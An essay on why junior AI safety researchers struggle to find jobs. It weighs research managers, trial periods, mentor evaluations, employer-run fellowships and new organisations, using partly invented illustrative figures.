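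*The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found a smaller and less lasting effect among Canadian men. Graduating in a typical recession reduced their earnings by about 9% at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. Graduates started at worse-paying firms and caught up by moving to better ones. Those with the weakest prospects moved less and could earn less permanently.

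AI safety could work similarly. A strong junior who can't find a safety job may spend two years at an ordinary technology company, gain the experience that employers want and then move into safety. A weaker junior, or one whose job teaches nothing relevant, may keep falling further behind people who got in early. Competition may also grow, since MATS applications have risen much faster than places.

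The analogy has serious limits. A recession affects everyone who graduates that year, whatever their ability, so economists can treat the timing largely as bad luck. AI safety programmes choose whom to reject, and the people they reject might have had slower careers even if accepted. Rejected applicants can also look for work in other fields, where many will earn more than they would have at a safety nonprofit. They lose the chance to do a particular kind of work, a loss that wages don't measure.

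The biggest difference may be the time scale. A Canadian graduate had ten years to recover, while someone who expects AI to transform research by 2033 has seven at most. A two-year delay would take up a large part of the time in which they hoped to be useful, even if their salary never suffered.

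## What could bring more juniors into jobs?

Juniors wait for jobs because employers lack supervisors, can't tell who is ready, expect juniors to start slowly or have no post to fill. Each obstacle has different remedies, and removing one may achieve little while another remains. For example, an organisation with a perfect test of readiness still couldn't hire a junior if nobody had time to supervise them.

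### Dividing up the supervisor's job

MATS gives part of the supervisor's work to research managers. By default, a mentor meets each fellow for 30 minutes a week, and they discuss only the past week's research and the next week's tasks. According to *What I like about MATS and research management*, by someone who has done the job, research managers handle nearly everything else. They hold fellows to their goals, help them prepare for mentor meetings, settle conflicts, and discuss career plans and even sleep. MATS's job advertisement, *Research Manager*, also lists giving feedback on drafts and making sure each project has a realistic plan for completion.

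MATS asks research managers for two to five years of experience in a mix of management, research, policy and mentoring, so a few juniors would qualify. The job pays $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London. In a recruitment post for MATS, Daniel Filan, then a senior research manager, wrote that a research manager usually handles about six fellows. At that rate, a cohort of 120 needs 20 research managers, whose salaries would total $2.6 million to $3.6 million a year in Berkeley.

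Filan reported that fellows estimated that research management helped them get 18% more done on average. At that rate, a manager with six fellows would add slightly more than the work of one extra fellow. He said it was plausible but not obvious that the estimates could be taken at face value. A commenter who had been a fellow said research management had more than doubled their productivity.

Earlier answers were less enthusiastic. Rocket and colleagues found that the median fellow in winter 2023-24 reported getting 10% more done and gaining ten productive hours. Ten hours is 2.5% of a ten-week programme at 40 hours a week, so the rest of the 10% would have to come from using the time better. The median fellow valued the service at $1,000. Six fellows paying that much would cover less than a fifth of a Berkeley manager's pay for three months, although a funder may value a fellow's progress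 at more than the fellow can afford to pay.

These surveys measure how much fellows gain, but an employer deciding whether to hire juniors also needs to know how much time its senior staff save. The hypothetical junior described earlier produces 0.5 units a year and uses eight hours a week of a supervisor whose own output is 3 units, so the organisation loses 0.1 units a year. If a research manager took over four of those hours, the organisation would gain 0.2. A full-time manager could do this for eight juniors and have a day a week left, and together the juniors would add 1.6 units a year instead of reducing output by 0.8. This calculation assumes that an hour with the manager is as good as an hour with the supervisor.

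How much a research manager can help depends on the manager's background. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) suggests that project managers and executive coaches can make excellent research managers, and that they needn't be great researchers. But MATS's recruitment post warns that being friendly and supportive isn't enough to do the job. An executive coach could keep a project on schedule but probably wouldn't notice that an exciting result came from a bug, so a supervisor would still have to check for that.

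The job also varies between organisations, as *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* warns. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) has hired for full-time and part-time posts and welcomed people from teaching or programme management. *Research Manager, AI Governance* advertises a part-time job for early-career people, who would guide 8 to 14 fellows. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, goes furthest in replacing the supervisor with a research manager. Its research affiliates have no line manager, and CLR's *Open Position* describes the research manager as their main source of regular support. But affiliates do conceptual research, so this may not suit a junior whose experiments need technical checks.

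### Finding or paying for supervisors

Research managers are themselves hard to hire. 80,000 Hours explains that the job requires both management experience and some knowledge of AI safety research, and that most people drawn to the field would rather do research than manage it. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that organisations with 10 to 30 staff mainly needed to hire amplifiers, the archetype that includes research managers, but that relatively few MATS alumni had become amplifiers.

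Experienced outsiders could fill some of these posts. *About my Job* describes a move from ten years as a technical product manager in finance to a research manager job at MATS in London. Most of Kidd's research managers had done research or data science, and a few had been product managers. If an organisation recruits such a person before advertising for juniors, the juniors wait longer while it finds the manager and the manager learns the field. But the new manager can then support several juniors at once, and the next group after them.

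Grants could also pay for existing researchers to spend more time supervising juniors, though this isn't among the recommendations that MATS Research collected from employers. Eight hours a week is a fifth of a researcher's time, which would cost $70,000 to $100,000 a year at the salaries Anthropic advertises for alignment work. The money helps if the organisation can pay somebody else to do the work the supervisor gives up, such as fundraising or maintaining code, but not if the supervisor gives up research that nobody else can do.

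More people may be willing to supervise juniors than employers' complaints suggest. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor in MATS's summer programme and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. He estimated that at least 100 of those rejected, and perhaps 150, were good enough, and he passes their names to other fellowships. He still considers mentorship the field's main bottleneck. Both could be true if many researchers can spare half an hour a week for three months but few can take responsibility for a junior employee all year. In that case, the rejected mentors could support many more fellowship places without adding any jobs.

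### Short trials or long placements?

Employers told MATS Research that they wanted to watch candidates for longer, in realistic conditions, because a three-month project often doesn't show who can work alone. Some also wanted shorter, four-week trials used only to decide whom to hire. They thought these would let them screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research. Only about three such trials would fit back to back in a three-month place, so these employers were presumably comparing them with a longer fellowship or assuming several candidates per supervisor.

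Long placements and short trials compete for the same supervisors. Suppose an employer has ten places for 48 weeks, and 30% of its candidates are ready to work with little supervision. In a four-week trial, 70% of the ready candidates and 25% of the others pass. In a 24-week placement, 90% of the ready candidates and 5% of the others pass. The employer could also start everyone on a trial and offer a placement to those who pass. All these rates are invented, and the third row assumes that errors in the trial are unrelated to errors in the placement.

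| Design | People tried | Ready people who pass | Others who pass | Share of passes who are ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-week trials | 120 | 25 | 21 | 55% |
| 24-week placements | 20 | 5 | 1 | 89% |
| Trial, then placement | 36 | 7 | Under 1 | 96% |

Trials find far more people who are ready for the job than placements do, but nearly half of those who pass would disappoint the employer. Trials suit an organisation that has many vacancies and can end a bad match early, especially for work such as engineering, where four weeks is long enough to finish something. Placements suit a small nonprofit that a bad hire would seriously harm. They also suit research in which the important test is what somebody does after their first idea fails.

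The table leaves out two drawbacks of trials. Newcomers need the most help in their first weeks, so supervising 120 people for a month each takes much more effort than supervising 20 for six months each. Candidates also give up more. Someone rejected after a four-week trial may have nothing to show for it, whereas a fellow rejected after a six-month placement usually leaves with a project and a reference. Someone with a job would have to use a month's leave or resign to do a trial.

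MATS already works in stages, although the first is much longer than four weeks. Its extension for fellows who meet a minimum standard now lasts 6 or 12 months, up from four in 2024, so the programme can observe them for longer. Anthropic has instead made its own fellowship shorter and larger. It announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and now takes far more people for four months each.

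### A standard evaluation from every mentor

A fellow's mentor has already watched them work for months, so a better report from the mentor could save the next employer from testing the fellow again. MATS Research proposes that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation covering research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence. If each evaluation took a mentor an hour, a cohort of 120 would need 120 hours, less than one candidate works in a four-week trial.

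MATS's existing mentor ratings don't cover independence. A useful form would have mentors rate it and also report how many hours of help the fellow needed each week, who chose the research question, and what the fellow did when an experiment failed. It should also show how the mentor rated earlier fellows, so that employers can tell strict mentors from generous ones.

Mentors may become less honest once their evaluations affect hiring. They usually like their fellows and benefit from their success, so marks could rise until they were as uninformative as ordinary academic references. If employers all use a standard evaluation, one mentor's bad judgement could also hurt a junior's chances with every one of them. Letting fellows add a response, or a second opinion from their research manager, would reduce that risk.

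MATS recommends people to employers based partly on their research plans. Kidd told Haimes that fellows submit these midway through the programme, explaining what danger they want to address, how their work would reduce it and what they intend to do. Reviewers' grades for these plans help decide who gets an extension, and MATS relies on them heavily when employers ask whom to hire. These grades barely agreed with mentors' ratings, so MATS should check whether they predict success in a job before relying on them so heavily.

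### Practice on large codebases

Even a junior who is clearly capable may need months to learn an employer's code. MATS Research recommends giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large model codebases, where they would work as a team. A fellow would learn how the existing system fits together, propose a change, and revise it after a colleague's review, without breaking anyone else's work. Most fellowship projects give little practice in this, because one or two people write the code from scratch and abandon it when the paper is finished.

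Fellows would need computing time. They would also need experienced engineers to review their changes, which would be harder to provide because such engineers are among the people the field is shortest of. A programme could employ one or two engineers to review changes for a whole cohort. MATS already offers some of this support, since its research managers can specialise in engineering and help fellows become stronger research engineers.

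Juniors can practise more cheaply on public tools. Anthropic's fellows have released software that traces how a language model arrives at an answer, and other researchers now use it. A junior could fix bugs in a tool like this or add features, and an employer could read the code and the reviewers' comments. But no outside codebase can fully reproduce a frontier lab's, so this practice should help more with research engineering than with implementation jobs.

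Better engineering skills would not address every complaint either. Haimes, who also works with Apart Research and its fellowship, said he had met one or two former MATS fellows with strong technical skills who were weaker at forming a hypothesis and testing it rigorously. Kidd replied that people learn this mainly through repeated attempts, and that he had found no reliable way to teach research taste. He also thinks a programme's selection matters more than its training. If he is right, codebase practice will most help people who already choose good questions and lack only engineering skills.

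### Fellowships that lead to a job

An employer that runs its own fellowship can try people out for months while training them on its own research. In Anthropic's four-month fellowship, mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. Juniors can apply because Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, published papers or machine-learning experience. However, it doesn't report how many fellows are junior.

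Anthropic says in its current fellowship announcement that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. In an earlier advertisement, it said that over 40% had received a full-time offer. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25% to 50% for offers. These figures are consistent if some fellows turned down their offers and the rate varied between cohorts. Anthropic doesn't guarantee any fellow a job.

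The programme costs about $125,000 per fellow, including about $65,000 for four months of stipend and $60,000 for computing, but not mentors' time. If 35% of fellows join Anthropic, it spends about $360,000 for each person it hires, which is roughly the bottom of the annual salary range it advertises for alignment work. Anthropic also gets the research the fellows produce.

Smaller organisations would struggle to copy this. A nonprofit with one vacancy and five fellows can hire at most 20% of them, however good they are. Anthropic's conversion rate partly reflects how fast its safety teams have been growing, and some of its former fellows might have got the same jobs by applying directly. The fellowship affects whom Anthropic hires, but the published figures don't show whether it has led the company to hire more juniors in total.

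Residencies give people in other roles a similar start. Zurek spent six months on the fieldbuilding track of the Astra fellowship, with a mentor and full-time professional development, and can't imagine having entered fieldbuilding from outside without something like it. The Generator Residency, a new programme, also trains generalists. Employers struggle to fill operations and fieldbuilding jobs, so these residencies may fill vacancies sooner than another research fellowship would.

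### New organisations

New organisations eventually need staff, and several incubators now help people start them, including Catalyze Impact, which supports nonprofits, and Seldon Lab. Some MATS alumni have also taken companies through Y Combinator, a general start-up programme. Kidd told Haimes that large nonprofit funders tend to provide three to six months of seed money for a first version of the project. He thought founders had a less obvious path than researchers, who know they need a good paper and a strong reference.

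That path still tends to favour researchers. Zurek points out that incubators and funders look for credibility, which people usually gain in the research fellowships that turn most non-researchers away. So an experienced manager who could run an organisation well may find it harder to get started than a researcher who has never managed anyone.

New organisations will probably create few junior jobs at first. Zurek guesses that the number founded each year is in the low tens and that fewer survive. If 20 survived and each hired two juniors in its first year, they would create 40 jobs, while Zurek expects people to complete at least 2,000 fellowships in 2026. A founder with no management experience may not be able to supervise even two juniors. Incubators could help by pairing researchers with experienced managers as co-founders.

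### Passing on the applicants who nearly got in

Some fellowships have empty places while others reject people they would have liked to accept. In MATS's cohort 10.0, mentors' teams ranked 63 people who didn't receive an offer. Another programme could interview them without making them restart the application process.

Zurek suggests that rejection emails could list similar programmes that are open or about to open, and tell applicants who met the standard that they did. Zurek also suggests that programmes could let applicants whom another programme narrowly rejected go straight to an interview, or keep a shared database of promising people. Many application forms already ask for permission to share applicants' details with other employers. Some rejected applicants get a recommendation to another programme, but this seems to depend on individual staff rather than a regular system.

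Sharing takes little effort, but a shared database could make selection worse if programmes copied each other's decisions. If a good applicant has a 20% chance at each of five programmes, and the programmes judge independently, the chance of at least one offer is 67%. If all five rely on the same score, it stays at 20%. Programmes should therefore pass on the names of people they recommend, without low scores or reasons for rejection, and let the next programme decide independently.

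Even a perfect exchange would mostly fill fellowship places. For jobs, an employer could recommend a strong runner-up to another employer with a similar vacancy. Hiring managers trust this kind of endorsement most.

### Would more fellowships only lengthen the queue?

Suppose 1,000 people finish fellowships each year and compete for 300 junior posts, so 30% of them get one. If the number of fellowship places doubles and the number of posts stays the same, more people get past the first selection, but only 15% of them get a post a few months later. The number left without one rises from 700 to 1,700.

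Employers benefit slightly from having more fellows to choose from. If the extra fellows are as good as the others and employers select as accurately as they would with an average structured interview, the people they hire will be about 0.17 standard deviations better on average. That is a small benefit for 1,000 more fellowships, and it goes to employers rather than to the juniors looking for jobs.

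Defenders of fellowships reply that fellows do useful research during the programme, so its value doesn't depend only on whether they later get permanent jobs. Anthropic credits one fellow with a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples. The method became a key part of the protections on some of Anthropic's released models. Anthropic picked a success to advertise, though, and a weaker programme's projects may be worth much less.

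Some fellows also start organisations, but this adds jobs slowly. Among MATS's earlier fellows, 10% co-founded an organisation that is still active, and the rate is probably lower for most other programmes. If 2% of the extra 1,000 fellows a year started organisations in pairs, they would create ten a year. If each organisation had three junior vacancies a year, the share of fellows who got a post would rise from 15% to 16.5%. Even if every organisation survived and kept hiring at that rate, the share would take ten years to return to 30%.

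The claim that current fellows will go on to become supervisors is harder to assess. Kidd told Haimes that MATS looks for people who can become research leads or field-builders soonest, not those who would improve most. Many fellows have mentored newcomers at SPAR or AI Safety Camp during MATS or just after it, and some of the best alumni now mentor at MATS or run teams at labs. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programmes, argues that earlier efforts had large and predictable effects on people who now work in the field.

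But most supervisors learn by working for several years, and doubling the number of fellowships doesn't give more people that chance. With 300 posts, the field trains 300 juniors a year on the job whether 1,000 or 2,000 people apply. The extra fellows can become supervisors if they gain experience in industry or a PhD and then return. If they mentor part-time in other fellowships instead, they help create more fellowship places. Earlier programmes may also have had larger effects because their fellows faced less competition for each job.

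The skills taught in the extra places therefore matter more than the number of places. Zurek thinks new programmes would still be valuable if they recruited more senior people or prepared them for jobs that employers can't fill, such as AI security. New programmes could also train research managers, since Kidd knows of no good training programme for amplifiers. If 100 of the extra 1,000 fellows became research managers, and each made room for three more juniors, there would be 600 junior posts for the other 1,900 fellows. About 32% would get one, slightly more than before the expansion. Employers would need money for 400 more salaries, and the plan would fail wherever a headcount limit, rather than a lack of supervision, kept juniors out.
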